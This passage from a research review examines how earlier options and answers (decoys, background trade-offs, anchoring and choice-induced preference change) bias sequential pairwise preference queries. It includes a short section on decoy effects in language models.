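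The researchers attribute this to shifts in attention between the options' advantages and disadvantages, but a simpler explanation is possible. Each row of the table pairs an order with the one that swaps the target (T) and competitor (C), with the decoy marked D. If the decoy had no effect, the swap would only exchange labels, so each row would average 50%.

| Order and target's relative share | Same order with T and C swapped | Average |
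|---|---|---|
| T, C, D: 42.0% | C, T, D: 57.6% | 49.8% |
| T, D, C: 42.7% | C, D, T: 60.3% | 51.5% |
| D, C, T: 45.9% | D, T, C: 57.8% | 51.9% |

The averages are all close to 50%, so most of the variation looks like an ordinary time-order effect. People tended to avoid the first rectangle and favour the second, whichever one the decoy resembled. The decoy itself shifted choices by about one percentage point. When options appear one after another, position therefore seems to be a much bigger problem than decoys, at least with stimuli like these.

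### Whether the preference outlasts the decoy

An earlier pair can act as a decoy only if its influence persists after the pair is gone. To test persistence, Shen and Liu (2016), in *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences*, asked 181 students to make six choices between a laptop with more memory and one with a faster processor. For about half of the students, each choice also included a decoy with the same memory as the high-memory laptop and a slower processor. In the first choice, the decoy raised the high-memory laptop's share from 30% to 63%, a clear violation of regularity.

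After a five-minute word puzzle, all the students chose from the same three laptops: one with high memory, one with a fast processor and one in between. Of the students who had seen decoys, 18% chose the high-memory laptop, compared with 6% of the others. The log-odds of choosing it over the fast laptop were about 1.4 higher in the decoy group, roughly the same as the shift in the last set that contained a decoy. But only 22 students chose the high-memory laptop, so a difference anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.5 is plausible.

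This is the most direct evidence here that a decoy can affect later choices, but the cause is uncertain. The decoy group had chosen high-memory laptops more often in the first stage, and some students may have repeated their earlier choices. The decoys also changed the trade-offs students saw, which can shift later choices through background contrast. The effect might also be smaller in a pairwise search, because these students saw six decoys that all favoured the same kind of laptop, each shown alongside both competing laptops.

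Shen and Liu emphasise another result, that choosing with decoys taught students what they wanted and so made them less likely to settle for the middle laptop. But the two groups chose the middle laptop almost equally often, 44% and 45% of the time. A difference appears only between students who had made the same number of high-memory choices, and that comparison is hard to interpret because the decoys had changed that number. The evidence is clearer in their first experiment, which covered six kinds of product. Students who had seen decoys later chose the middle option 31% of the time, against 47% for those who had not. Amir and Levav had reached the opposite conclusion in 2008, finding that people who chose with a decoy became less certain about which attributes mattered to them.

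### Pairwise presentation as a remedy

If decoys distort choices when three options are shown together, showing two at a time might improve choices. Das (2026) makes this case mathematically in *Pairwise Beats All-at-Once*. Suppose a buyer notices each displayed option with probability p, and chooses correctly if she notices all of them. With three options at once, she succeeds with probability p³. If she instead compares two options and then compares the winner with the third, she must notice both options in each round, so the probability is p⁴. Showing all three at once is better if p is the same in both formats.

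Showing options in pairs works better only if people pay more attention to each option when there are fewer of them. If p is 70% with three options, it has to be at least 77% with two. Such an improvement is plausible, but the argument assumes it without measuring it. The model also assumes that the two rounds are independent, so it can't show that a decoy in the first round is harmless in the second.

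### Decoys and language models

If each query to a language model starts a fresh conversation, a decoy can affect the answer only by appearing in the same prompt. *Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) tested such decoys with products described by price and quality. Adding a decoy made GPT-4 choose the target 38 percentage points more often when the target was the more expensive product, but only 5 points more often when it was the cheaper one. Other models of the time were inconsistent. Flan-T5 chose the cheaper target 20 points more often with a decoy, but the more expensive target 18 points less often. The decrease occurred because Flan-T5 almost always chose the more expensive of two products, and when the decoy cost even more, it sometimes chose the decoy.

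Later results are mixed. *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning with Representative Agents for Traffic Modeling* (2025) used a language model to guide route choices in a traffic simulation. Adding a road that was clearly worse than an existing one raised the existing road's share of traffic from 69% to 74% in one setting and from 55% to 66% in another, although few travellers used the new road. These shares came from repeated rounds of choice and learning, which could have amplified a small initial bias.

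Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, found the opposite pattern in Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option in a list. They asked it to classify short texts and measured the log-odds between the correct label and the strongest wrong one. Adding a label similar to the wrong one moved the log-odds by 0.10 towards the correct label, because the new label took probability from the one it resembled. An attraction effect would have moved them towards the wrong label. A label similar to the correct one had no detectable average effect when it came last in the list. The added labels were similar to existing ones but not inferior versions of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about true decoys.

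Adding an irrelevant label to the list typically shifted the log-odds by about 0.2, beyond the model's ordinary randomness, even when that label received at most 0.1% of the probability. Putting up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions in the same request as a two-option choice changed the average probability of the correct label by less than 0.001. Asking a separate yes/no question about each label almost eliminated the influence of the list, but the model then picked the correct label 8.7 percentage points less often.

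## Contrast with the trade-offs in earlier pairs

When one computer in a pair has more memory and a higher price, the pair implies a price for the extra memory. Computer x has 16 gigabytes more than y and costs $300 more, which is $18.75 for each extra gigabyte. That may look cheap to a buyer whose last pair worked out to $40 a gigabyte and expensive to one whose last pair worked out to $10. Background contrast occurs when the trade-offs in earlier sets of options alter a later choice in this way. Unlike the attraction effect, it doesn't require an inferior option, so almost any pair in a search could cause it.

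### The background experiments

The main evidence comes from *Choice in Context* (Simonson and Tversky, 1992), which reported a series of questionnaire studies with students. In one study, students made three background choices between computers, then two target choices. An extra kilobyte of memory cost $4 in the background pairs for half the students and 50 cents for the other half. Both groups saw the same target pairs, in which it cost $2. Students chose the computer with more memory in 52% of target choices after the $4 background and 18% after the 50-cent background.

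Another experiment used gifts that combined cash with coupons for books or compact discs. One student, drawn at random, would receive a gift he or she had chosen. Getting a coupon meant giving up $15 or $5 in cash in the background pairs and $10 in the target pairs. In the target pairs, the share choosing the gift with more cash was 73% after the $5 background pairs and 47% after the $15 background pairs.

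A single earlier pair was enough to produce the effect. In this version, the target pair offered 640 kilobytes for $1,000 or 720 kilobytes for $1,200. Among students who had first seen a pair in which 20 extra kilobytes cost $300, 62% chose the larger memory. Among those who had seen a pair in which 460 extra kilobytes cost $100, 32% did. The table gives the results of eight such comparisons, with the gifts counted by coupons. Its last column is the difference in log-odds between the two groups.

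| Product and attribute | Earlier pairs | More of the attribute, after expensive background | More of the attribute, after cheap background | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers, memory | 3 | 52% | 18% | 1.6 |
| Gifts, coupons | 3 | 53% | 27% | 1.1 |
| Computers, memory | 1 | 62% | 32% | 1.2 |
| Tyres, warranty | 1 | about 67% | 43% | 1.0 |
| Computers, memory (second design) | 1 | 80% | 40% | 1.8 |
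| Paper towels, quality | 1 | 72% | 50% | 0.9 |
| Dental insurance, coverage | 1 | 50% | 21% | 1.3 |
| Dental insurance, coverage (second design) | 1 | 70% | 42% | 1.2 |

These are large effects. In the registered report on decoys, the target's relative share was about 60%, so moving the decoy from one option to the other changed the log-odds by about 0.8. Every difference in the table is larger than that. But the backgrounds were extreme, with the price of memory differing by a factor of eight in the first experiment and about seventy in the third. No group had a neutral background, so the data can't show whether the expensive pairs, the cheap pairs or both shifted the choices. Each group had only about 50 to 110 students, and the studies were done long before preregistration was common.

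The two groups had also just given different answers. In the single-pair computer experiment, 91% of the first group had chosen the machine with less memory in the background pair, and 94% of the second group had chosen the one with more. A habit of repeating the previous answer would therefore have reduced the effect, while a habit of alternating would have increased it.

### The Tversky–Simonson model

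Simonson and Tversky's explanation is that the background changes the weights on the attributes. The value of an option is still a weighted sum, but the rate at which the buyer exchanges one attribute for another is an average of her own rate and the rates she has been seeing. For memory and price, this can be written as

r = (1 − k) r₀ + k m,

where r₀ is the price per gigabyte she would normally accept, m is the mean price per gigabyte in the background, and k, between 0 and 1, measures how much she depends on context.

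Suppose the buyer in the running example has an r₀ of $25 and k is 0.5. If a gigabyte cost $40 in earlier pairs, r rises to $32.50, and if it cost $10, r falls to $17.50. With the weight on price held at 0.004 per dollar, the 16 extra gigabytes of x add 2.08 to its utility after the expensive pairs and 1.12 after the cheap ones, instead of 1.6. The extra $300 still subtracts 1.2. The utility gap is therefore 0.88 after the expensive pairs and −0.08 after the cheap ones, and she picks x 71% and 48% of the time, respectively, instead of 60%. In the general equation, c is +0.48 in the first case and −0.48 in the second.

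The term "contrast" can be confusing here because the same change in the buyer's choices can be described in two ways. Her judgment of the deal moves away from the background, since $18.75 looks cheaper after $40. But the price she is willing to pay moves towards the background, which on its own would count as assimilation.

In this model, c equals 0.004 × k × (m − r₀) × the difference in memory between the two computers. It is zero for two computers with the same memory and twice as large for a pair 32 gigabytes apart as for a pair 16 gigabytes apart. This is worse for a search than a fixed bonus for one option would be, because a program based on a stable utility function would overestimate from the buyer's answers how much she values memory, and apply that overestimate to every computer in the set, including ones she never sees.

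The experiments offer only weak support for averaging in dollars. The two backgrounds differed by $3.50 per kilobyte in the three-pair computer experiment and by almost $15 in the single-pair one, yet the single pair didn't have a larger effect. One pair may have less influence than three, or people may notice that memory was expensive without keeping track of how expensive it was.

Tversky and Simonson's *Context-Dependent Preferences* (1993) keeps this weighting process for the background and adds a second component for the options on offer, based on comparing them two at a time. Write A(x, y) for the total of x's advantages over y. In the comparison with y, x then earns

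R(x, y) = A(x, y) / (A(x, y) + δ(A(y, x))),

where δ is an increasing function that makes disadvantages count for more than advantages of the same size. Without any background, x has an advantage of 1.6 in memory and y has one of 1.2 in price. If δ doubles its input, x earns 1.6/(1.6 + 2.4), or 0.40, and y earns 1.2/(1.2 + 3.2), or 0.27.

With only two options, the second component always favours the one that is already ahead, provided both components use the same weights, because R(x, y) exceeds R(y, x) exactly when A(x, y) exceeds A(y, x). The second component can therefore strengthen a preference within a pair but never reverse it, so any reversal must come from the background weights.

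The second component's known problems matter little here. Roe, Busemeyer and Townsend (2001) proved in *Multialternative Decision Field Theory* that this component can't explain why a new option tends to take most of its share from options that resemble it, but that failure arises only with three or more options. A program that shows only pairs couldn't estimate such a component anyway. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, studied a general model in which each displayed option can raise or lower the utility of the others, and proved that choices from sets of a single size never determine the model's parameters.

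### Market prices, ranges and averages

Simonson and Tversky acknowledge that the computer results might be rational. Someone who has seen memory at $4 a kilobyte can reasonably infer that $2 is a good price, and someone who has seen it at 50 cents can infer the opposite. Buyers who do this have learned something about the market, and their tastes may not have changed.

This explanation is much less convincing for the gifts. If a student would give up at most $10 for a book coupon, an earlier offer at $5 or $15 gives her no obvious reason to change her mind. She might still have taken the experimenter's exchange rates as a hint about what coupons are worth. Studies that set the comparison values at random address this possibility, and Cunningham (2011) cites several in *Comparisons and Choice* that still found the usual patterns. Cunningham suggests that people follow a rule that works well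 when comparisons are informative and keep following it when they aren't.

A buyer can also learn about her own preferences. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) models people as unsure what options are worth to them because some comparisons are difficult. Suppose the buyer can't easily compare x with y but sees at once that y is better than an unavailable computer z. She can rule out that y is worth less than z, so y becomes more attractive relative to x, even if x is the better choice for her. This explains why an earlier option can influence a choice when it is clearly worse than one member of the current pair. The model is harder to apply to the gifts, where every pair involved a real trade-off.

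*Rational Choice in Context* argues more generally that some context effects reflect coherent updating in response to valid cues. If so, a buyer's later answers could be a better guide to what she wants than her early ones. Her answers, taken together, would still violate the assumption that the same utility function produced all of them.

The range of values students had seen for each attribute could also explain the results. A difference of $200 may seem small to someone who has seen prices spread over $2,000 and large to someone who has seen them spread over $300. In the single-pair computer experiment, the target pair differed by 80 kilobytes and $200. Counting the target pair itself, those differences covered 67% of the memory range and 36% of the price range for students who had seen expensive memory, and 14% and 57% for the others. A student who judged differences relative to the range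 would therefore have behaved as the trade-off account predicts.

The same is true of all eight comparisons in the table, so they can't rule out the range explanation. Simonson and Tversky reject it because Huber and Puto found in a 1983 study that changing the exchange rate affected choices but extending the range had no significant effect. That study concerned decoys shown together with the other options, and a later meta-analysis by Heath and Chatterjee suggested that range effects do occur in such experiments.

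Cunningham proposes a related account based on the size of the values rather than their spread. Seeing larger values of an attribute makes a person less sensitive to differences in it, so high prices make her care less about price. One of Simonson and Tversky's designs happens to test the simplest version, in which only the average matters. One group first chose between 880 kilobytes for $1,200 and 480 kilobytes for $1,000. The other first chose between 720 kilobytes for $1,500 and 640 kilobytes for $700. Both pairs average 680 kilobytes and $1,100, so this version predicts no difference between the groups, but they differed by 1.8 logits, the largest difference in the table.

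An experiment could separate the effect of trade-offs from most of these alternatives by changing only how the options are paired. Suppose four computers have 16 gigabytes of memory for $800, 24 for $1,300, 40 for $900 and 64 for $1,400. If one group sees the first paired with the second and the third with the fourth, extra memory costs about $63 and $21 a gigabyte. If another group sees the first paired with the third and the second with the fourth, it costs about $4 and $2.50. Both groups would see the same four computers, and therefore the same ranges, averages and evidence about the market, so a difference in their later choices would have to come from how the computers were paired.

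Trade-offs are unlikely to be the only influence, though. Simonson and Tversky also report a choice between two calculator batteries, one with an expected life of 12 hours and a 2% chance of corrosion, the other with 14 hours and 4%. When the list also contained an unavailable battery with 10 hours and no risk, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When the unavailable battery had 16 hours and a 6% risk, only 40% did, a difference of 1.1 in log-odds. Each extra hour added one percentage point of risk throughout, so the trade-off never changed. People seem to have favoured whichever available battery was the middle option of the three.

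Options that people can see but not choose don't always have such a consistent effect. Simonson and Tversky also displayed unavailable options that were clearly better than one of the two available options but not the other. The share of people who chose the clearly worse option sometimes fell, sometimes rose and sometimes stayed the same. They suggest that the effect may depend on why people think the option is unavailable, since a product can be out of stock because it is popular or because it isn't.

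Simonson and Tversky expect context to matter less when people have well-established preferences, such as a brand they always buy. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) attributes to them the stronger claim that the background has no effect in such cases. Familiarity with a type of product isn't enough to remove the effect. Students know paper towels well, but the table still shows a difference of 0.9 logits for that product.

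The form of the question may also affect how much context influences the answer. *Why Context Influences Preferences Elicited with Willingness to Pay Less* reports 22 studies of a theory that people who state a price compare the product with market prices, which weakens the influence of context. This complicates the usual argument for pairwise queries, because although comparing two options cancels drift that affects both equally, context may influence a choice more than a stated price.

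### Longer series of questions

Economists who measure the value of environmental improvements or medical treatments often ask each person a series of questions, as a preference search does. They distinguish two kinds of order effect. A position-dependent effect, such as fatigue or practice, depends only on how many questions the person has already answered. A precedent-dependent effect, such as background contrast, depends on what the earlier questions contained.

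The distinction affects how a researcher can deal with the problem. If fatigue doubles the buyer's noise, her gap between x and y shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2 and she picks x 55% of the time, whatever she saw earlier. A researcher can estimate this effect by asking some people about the pair early and others late. A precedent-dependent effect has no single value for the tenth question, because it depends on what each person saw before. Randomising the order makes the effect look like noise across people, but each person's answers still depend on the order they got.

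Earlier research had concentrated on a task's position in the sequence. Day and Pinto Prades (2010), in *Ordering anomalies in choice experiments*, found that the specific order of tasks also matters. The anomalies resembled those in older surveys that ask people whether they would pay a stated price for something. In this literature, Cunningham notes, people will pay less for a given quantity after a question about a larger quantity, and more after a question with a higher price. Both patterns fit the averaging formula, since a larger quantity at the same price implies a lower price per unit, and a higher price for the same quantity implies a higher one.

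Day and Bateman tested both kinds of effect in a large experiment on improvements to tap water. Its factorial design let them look for changes in people's preferences between attributes and options as well as changes in the randomness of their answers. They found robust order effects. Telling some participants about all the choice tasks in advance changed the pattern of effects on preferences but did not eliminate it.

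That result counts against the purely informational explanation. If earlier tasks mattered only because they showed what was available and at what price, people who had seen every task in advance would have had nothing left to learn from the order. Some may have skimmed or forgotten the preview, so information could still explain part of the effect. The finding suggests that previewing the options in a preference search would, at best, only partly reduce the effect.

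Health researchers face the same difficulty when they ask people to value several illnesses in a row. In the time trade-off method, people judge how many years in full health would be as good as a longer period in poor health. If ten years with an illness seem equal to seven healthy years, the illness gets a value of 0.7. A contrast effect would make a moderate illness seem less bad after a severe one than after a mild one. In *Sequence effects in time trade-off valuation of hypothetical health states*, Pinto-Prades, McHugh and colleagues (2019) describe their study as the first explicit test for sequence effects in this method. They consider both a health state's position in the sequence and the state that came before it. These surveys inform decisions about which treatments to fund, so an effect of the previous question could influence who receives care.

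It is less clear how long background contrast lasts, because the students in Simonson and Tversky's study made their target choices directly after the background ones. The shift that Shen and Liu found five minutes after their laptop decoys may be an example of background contrast, since getting more memory in those decoys meant giving up a lot of processor speed.

### Decision by sampling

Decision by sampling, a theory that Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed in 2006, does without a stable utility scale. According to the theory, people judge an amount by comparing it with a sample of other amounts, some from memory and some from the current situation. The amount's value is its rank in that sample, measured as the proportion of comparisons in which it compares favorably.

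Suppose the buyer recalls prices of $600, $950, $1,000, $1,100, $1,500 and $1,600. At $900, computer y is cheaper than five of the six, and at $1,200, computer x is cheaper than two, so the price difference between them is worth half the scale. If she instead recalls $600, $700, $800, $1,300, $1,500 and $1,600, each computer is cheaper than three of the six and the price difference is worth nothing. The range is the same in both cases, and only the number of remembered prices between $900 and $1,200 matters.

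There is some evidence that rank affects financial decisions. In three experiments reported in *Financial Prospect Relativity*, Vlaev, Chater and Stewart (2007) asked people to choose savings amounts and levels of investment risk. They varied the range by offering either a full set of options or a limited part of it, and varied the ranks by offering skewed sets. Choices shifted with an option's position in the range and with its rank. But people saw the options together, so the results provide little evidence about amounts that people have to remember from earlier questions.

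Simonson and Tversky's experiments allow a stricter test because the theory makes a definite prediction for each of them. In the single-pair computer experiment, neither background contained a price between $1,000 and $1,200 or a memory size between 640 and 720 kilobytes. The background therefore couldn't change the difference in rank between the two target computers, so the theory predicts no effect. In the three-pair version, the memory sizes were identical in both backgrounds. The first target pair cost $1,380 and $1,780, and each background contained exactly two prices between them. The second pair cost $2,020 and $2,148, and neither background contained a price between them. The theory again predicts no effect, but the log-odds differed by 1.2 in the single-pair experiment and 1.6 in the three-pair version.

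The same calculation predicts no effect for the tyres or for either design with dental insurance. In the other three comparisons, some background values equal the target values or fall between them, and the theory predicts the direction that Simonson and Tversky observed. Yet the average difference is about 1.3 logits both in the five experiments where ranks predict no effect and in the three where they predict one. Prices that students remembered from real shops wouldn't change the prediction, since students in both halves of each experiment should have had similar memories.

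The theory could fit these results better if people counted only clear wins. In the single-pair experiment, for example, 720 kilobytes is noticeably more than the 620 in the background pair, while 640 is barely more. But the same rule would make the price difference seem larger, because $1,200 is clearly more than the $950 in that pair and $1,000 is only slightly more. Whether the rule predicts the right choice depends on how much weight each attribute gets, and the theory was supposed to explain those weights.

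## Carry-over from the previous answer

A buyer's own answers can influence her next one, separately from the trade-offs she has seen. Suppose she has just chosen computer x over y, which has less memory, and the program now asks her to compare x with z, which has the most memory of the three. With the utilities used so far, she picks z 69% of the time. If she tends to favour more memory again because her last answer did, an effect known as assimilation to the previous response, a shift of 0.3 logits towards z raises this to 75%. But if choosing x has made x more attractive by 0.3 logits, z falls to 62%. Psychologists call this choice-induced preference change. It would affect every later pair that includes x, whereas a tendency to repeat the previous answer may fade within a query or two.

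A third process is anchoring, in which a number that a person has just considered pulls her next numerical estimate toward it. It is less obvious how anchoring would affect a choice.

### Separating the last answer from the last item

The last item and the last answer usually go together, since people give high estimates to expensive things. To separate their effects, psychologists use the regression

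J(n) = a + α₀P(n) + α₁P(n−1) + β₁J(n−1) + error,

where J(n) is the judgment on trial n and P(n) is the true value of the item. A positive β₁ means that judgments move towards the previous answer, and a negative α₁ means that they move away from the previous item. Studies of loudness and similar sensations usually find both.

Matthews and Stewart (2009), in *Psychophysics and the judgment of price*, found the same pattern in a more familiar task. Twenty-five people estimated the prices of 100 Ikea chairs from photographs, in random order and without feedback. With prices and estimates in logarithms, the average coefficients were 0.512 for the current chair's price, −0.034 for the last chair's price and 0.163 for the last estimate. Doubling the last estimate goes with an increase of about 12% in the next one if the last chair's price is held fixed, and doubling that price goes with a decrease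 of about 2% if the last estimate is held fixed. Assimilation was the more consistent effect. The coefficient for the last estimate was positive for 23 of the 25 people, and the coefficient for the last price was negative for 19. Both effects were small. The current chair's price explained 49% of the variance in estimates, and the last price and last estimate together added less than 4%.

The signs of these coefficients don't prove that either the last answer or the last chair caused anything, because slow drift in a person's general idea of chair prices could produce the same signs. Suppose that, because of this drift, a fraction ρ of her error on one trial carries over to the next. Substituting this into the regression gives a coefficient of ρ on the last estimate and −ρα₀ on the last price. With ρ at 0.163, drift alone would produce a coefficient of −0.083 on the last price, a larger apparent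 contrast effect than the −0.034 that Matthews and Stewart found.

Drift can't be the whole explanation, though, because it would leave the last chair's price with no overall effect on the next estimate. The price has a direct effect of −0.034, but a more expensive chair also raises the last estimate, so the total effect is −0.034 + 0.163 × 0.512, or about +0.05. The total is positive for 19 of the 25 people. Doubling the last chair's price therefore raised the next estimate by three or four per cent, a slight shift towards the last item.

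In two further experiments, Matthews and Stewart varied whether people learned the true price after each estimate. Feedback reduced how far each estimate shifted toward the previous one. It also made estimates shift toward the previous item's true price (assimilation) rather than away from it (contrast). People seem to use the most recent price they have in mind as a reference point, whether they guessed it or were told it.

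### Anchoring on a number

In *Variations on anchoring*, Bahník, Houdek and colleagues (2019) tested whether one estimate influences the next when the two concern different things. They asked 388 people to estimate, for example, the weight of a donkey. Some had just estimated the weight of a fox, and others the weight of an elephant. Each person did this for 22 scales, such as weight, speed and temperature. The table shows how many standard deviations the final estimates moved from those of people who had answered no earlier question.

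| Before the final estimate | Low item (fox) | High item (elephant) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the other item | −0.10 | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| Say which of the two is greater | −0.06 | +0.01 | 0.07 |
| Estimate the other item, then say which is greater | −0.18 | +0.20 | 0.38 |
| Picture both items on a scale, then estimate one | −0.04 | +0.01 | 0.05 |

The second row is the most relevant to a preference search. Deciding whether a donkey weighs more than an elephant is a pairwise query, and it had no detectable effect on the estimate that followed. Anchoring appeared only after people had produced a number. This fits the theory that an anchor distorts the response scale. After someone has written down thousands of kilograms for an elephant, 200 kilograms sounds light, so they give a larger number for a donkey even though their idea of the donkey hasn't changed. The last row also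 fits this theory, because giving people two reference points on the scale removed most of the effect.

If anchoring works this way, it should have little effect on a choice, because a person choosing between two computers doesn't have to translate her liking into a number. But the experiment measured only estimates, so it can't show that one choice has no effect on the next. A person could still repeat part of her previous choice by picking the same side of the screen, deciding on the same attribute or choosing the same option.

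Valuations can also change over a session even when earlier answers don't influence later ones. In *Attention and Novelty*, Belton and Sugden (2018) gave people three mugs and three luxury chocolate bars, one at a time, and found the lowest price at which they would sell each one. People valued the first item more highly than later ones, and valued whichever type of good they met first more highly than the other type. Pairwise comparison removes any drift that affects both options equally, such as a general decline, but it doesn't remove a premium for the first type when someone compares a mug with a chocolate bar.

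### The free-choice experiment

The idea that choosing changes preferences goes back to an experiment the psychologist Jack Brehm published in 1956. In the usual version, people rate or rank a set of items, choose between two they placed close together, and then rate or rank the set again. The chosen item tends to rise and the rejected one to fall. Psychologists call this "spreading", and for decades they took it as evidence that people justify their choices to themselves by adjusting their preferences.

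Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, objected that spreading can appear even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose many buyers each rate two computers 7. Ratings are imprecise, so half of the buyers actually like the first computer better by one point and half like the second better by one point. If 80% of them choose the one they really prefer, the chosen computer is on average better by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. A second rating with fresh errors will show this gap, where the first showed none. The experimenter then mistakes a difference that existed before the choice, and was revealed by it, for a change in preference.

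The same problem affects experiments in which the final measure is another choice. Egan, Santos and Bloom selected three stickers that a child seemed to like equally, had the child choose between two of them, and then offered the rejected one against the third. Children took the rejected sticker 37% of the time, compared with 53% in a control group that had made no first choice. If the stickers are A, B and C and the child chose A over B, only three of the six possible orders of preference agree with that choice: ABC, ACB and CAB. C ranks above B in two of those three. If their preferences were stable and they made no errors, children would take the rejected sticker about a third of the time.

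Even without a history term, a latent utility model lowers its estimate of B's utility when A beats B, and so predicts that B will lose to C more often than not. The history term c should capture only a shift beyond that prediction.

Chen and Risen also presented a theorem that stable preferences produce spreading under three general assumptions about choices and ratings. Alós-Ferrer and Shi (2015), in *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, showed that the theorem is incorrect as stated, although it can be recovered in a particular case. The concern about the experiment still holds, because Chen and Risen demonstrated the artifact directly. They had people rank 15 art prints twice and choose between the prints they had first ranked seventh and ninth. Half made this choice before the second ranking, and the other half made it afterward, when it could no longer affect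 either ranking.

Among the 80 people in the first study, the chosen and rejected prints moved apart by 2.20 ranks when the choice came between the two rankings and by 1.75 when it came after both. Most of the apparent effect was therefore an artifact. Each person made 12 choices but received only one of the chosen posters, so they may have felt little need to justify their choices. In the second study, 100 people knew that they would get the print they chose. The prints moved apart by 1.94 ranks when the choice came between the rankings and by 0.94 when it came after both, a difference that just missed significance. The pooled estimate of the real effect is about 0.8 ranks with a standard error of about 0.4, which is suggestive at best.

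### Designs that meet the objection

Chen and Risen's control measures what people would have chosen anyway. Arad (2012), in *Past Decisions Do Affect Future Choices*, avoided the problem more simply by randomly assigning people to make an earlier choice or not and then analysing everyone. Israeli students read descriptions of women who hoped to adopt a five-year-old orphan and picked the most suitable. A group of 136 first chose between A and B and then among A, B and C, while a group of 120 chose among all three from the start.

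Candidate C won 32.4% of the choices in the first group and 46.7% in the second, a difference of 0.6 in log-odds. Nobody was selected based on an earlier answer, so prior preferences can't explain the gap. But the first group had also spent longer getting to know A and B, so familiarity might have helped both candidates, regardless of which one a student had chosen. In another experiment, Arad found that people viewed a candidate's characteristics more favourably after choosing her, which fits a real change in attitude better than it fits familiarity alone.

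Other researchers have prevented the first choice from revealing anything. Arad describes a study in which people rated some items and then chose between two hidden ones, which they believed they had seen for two thousandths of a second. The experimenters never showed them these items, but people still rated the one they had "chosen" more highly afterwards. The drawback, as Arad notes, is that people rarely choose blind in ordinary life.

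Reviews of the corrected experiments suggest that the effect is real. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, pooled free-choice studies designed to remove the artifact and still found that choices change preferences. *Choice both affects and reflects preferences* (2014) reached a similar conclusion. However, most of this literature measures ratings or rankings, and a small rise in a rating may not change many choices.

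### Null results with lotteries

Economists have looked for the same effects in choices between lotteries and found very little. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2021), in *Does choice change preferences?*, randomised the first choice without deceiving anyone. They paired a target lottery with another that was either plainly worse, so people would choose the target, or plainly better, so they would reject it. Later, everyone chose between the target and a third lottery they hadn't seen before. Each person did this for eight targets.

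The researchers registered the plan in advance and analysed 586 people, after excluding those who had picked a plainly worse lottery at least once. People who had chosen the targets earlier picked them 6.05 times out of eight on average, compared with 6.02 for people who had rejected them and 6.06 for a further group that had never seen them. With statistical controls, having chosen a target raised its later share by 1.3 percentage points (standard error 1.6), so an increase of more than about 4 or 5 points is unlikely. On the four pairs where people were closest to indifferent, the estimate was 2.6 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

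This experiment also tested whether an earlier pair can act as a decoy. In some versions the inferior lottery was worse than the target but not worse than the third lottery, as in the attraction effect, and in others it was worse than both. The type of inferior lottery made no detectable difference. All eight early choices came before any of the later ones, so the experiment could have missed a decoy effect that fades within a few queries.

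Wilcox (2024), in *Conditional Independence in a Binary Choice Experiment*, tested whether one choice affects the next. Conditional independence is the statistical term for the standard model's assumption that history doesn't affect the answers. Wilcox gave 204 people 100 pairs of lotteries, each with a riskier and a safer option. Twelve target pairs appeared twice, 50 trials apart. One appearance followed a pair in which the riskier lottery was attractive, and the other followed a pair in which the safer one was. In these preceding pairs, people chose the intended lottery about 86% of the time.

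The test compares each person with herself, so differences in taste between people can't produce a false effect. Each target pair scores +1 if the person took the riskier lottery only after a risky choice, −1 if she took it only after a safe choice, and 0 otherwise. The average score was 0.0069, with a standard error of 0.0084. The two preceding choices differed in only 76% of cases, and the rest score 0, so we divide the average by 0.76. This shows that people took the riskier lottery 0.9 percentage points more often after a risky choice, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to +3.1 points. For an evenly balanced pair, 3.1 points is about 0.12 logits. A single background pair shifted the choices of Simonson and Tversky's students by about ten times as much.

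The test is less sensitive to passing moods than to a direct habit of repeating. Wilcox planned for a 90% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2 between successive choices, in a model where the overall popularity of each lottery stays fixed. In that model, a choice predicts the next one because it reflects something temporary, such as a brief taste for risk. But when 86% of people make the expected choice, that choice reveals little about anyone's mood. An odds ratio of 2 would then change an evenly split target choice by only about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a weaker link of this kind.

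Two opposing effects may also have cancelled each other out. To get people to choose the riskier lottery, Wilcox had to make it a good deal, and an ordinary gamble may look poor after a good one. Background contrast would then reduce risky choices in the same trials where repetition would increase them. Wilcox notes a different kind of cancellation, in which some people repeat their previous choice and others alternate. The experiment also tested only for effects of the immediately preceding choice.

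Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, tested whether earlier trials explain why people choose differently when they see the same options again. They gave 155 people the same 50 pairs of lotteries four times, alternating between two fixed orders. If earlier trials influence choices, people should repeat their choices more often when the order is the same. Participants made the same choice 80.7% of the time overall, and matching the order changed the log-odds of agreement by a negligible 0.001.

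Blocks with matching orders were always two apart, while blocks with different orders could be neighbours, so the researchers varied the spacing in a second experiment. Twenty-eight people answered the same pairs 12 times over three sessions, and the order again had no effect on consistency.

These experiments could detect only fairly large effects of history. If the probability of a choice varies with history, matching the order raises the rate of agreement by twice the variance of that probability. For example, if history shifts an evenly balanced choice by 0.6 logits in either direction, the probability is about 65% or 35%, and matching the order raises agreement by about 4 percentage points, enough for the first experiment to detect. A shift of 0.3 logits raises agreement by only 1 point, and a shift of 0.1 by about a tenth of a point. Matching the order also doesn't fully match the history,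 because people sometimes answer the preceding pairs differently.

The same data do show changes over time. People were less likely to repeat a choice when the two occasions were further apart, which could reflect memory of earlier answers or a slow change in how they chose. They also became more consistent with practice, but in the first experiment they increasingly chose the lottery with the smaller chance of the worst outcome over the one with the higher expected value. A stable utility with constant noise would not predict this trend, even though the order of the trials made no difference.

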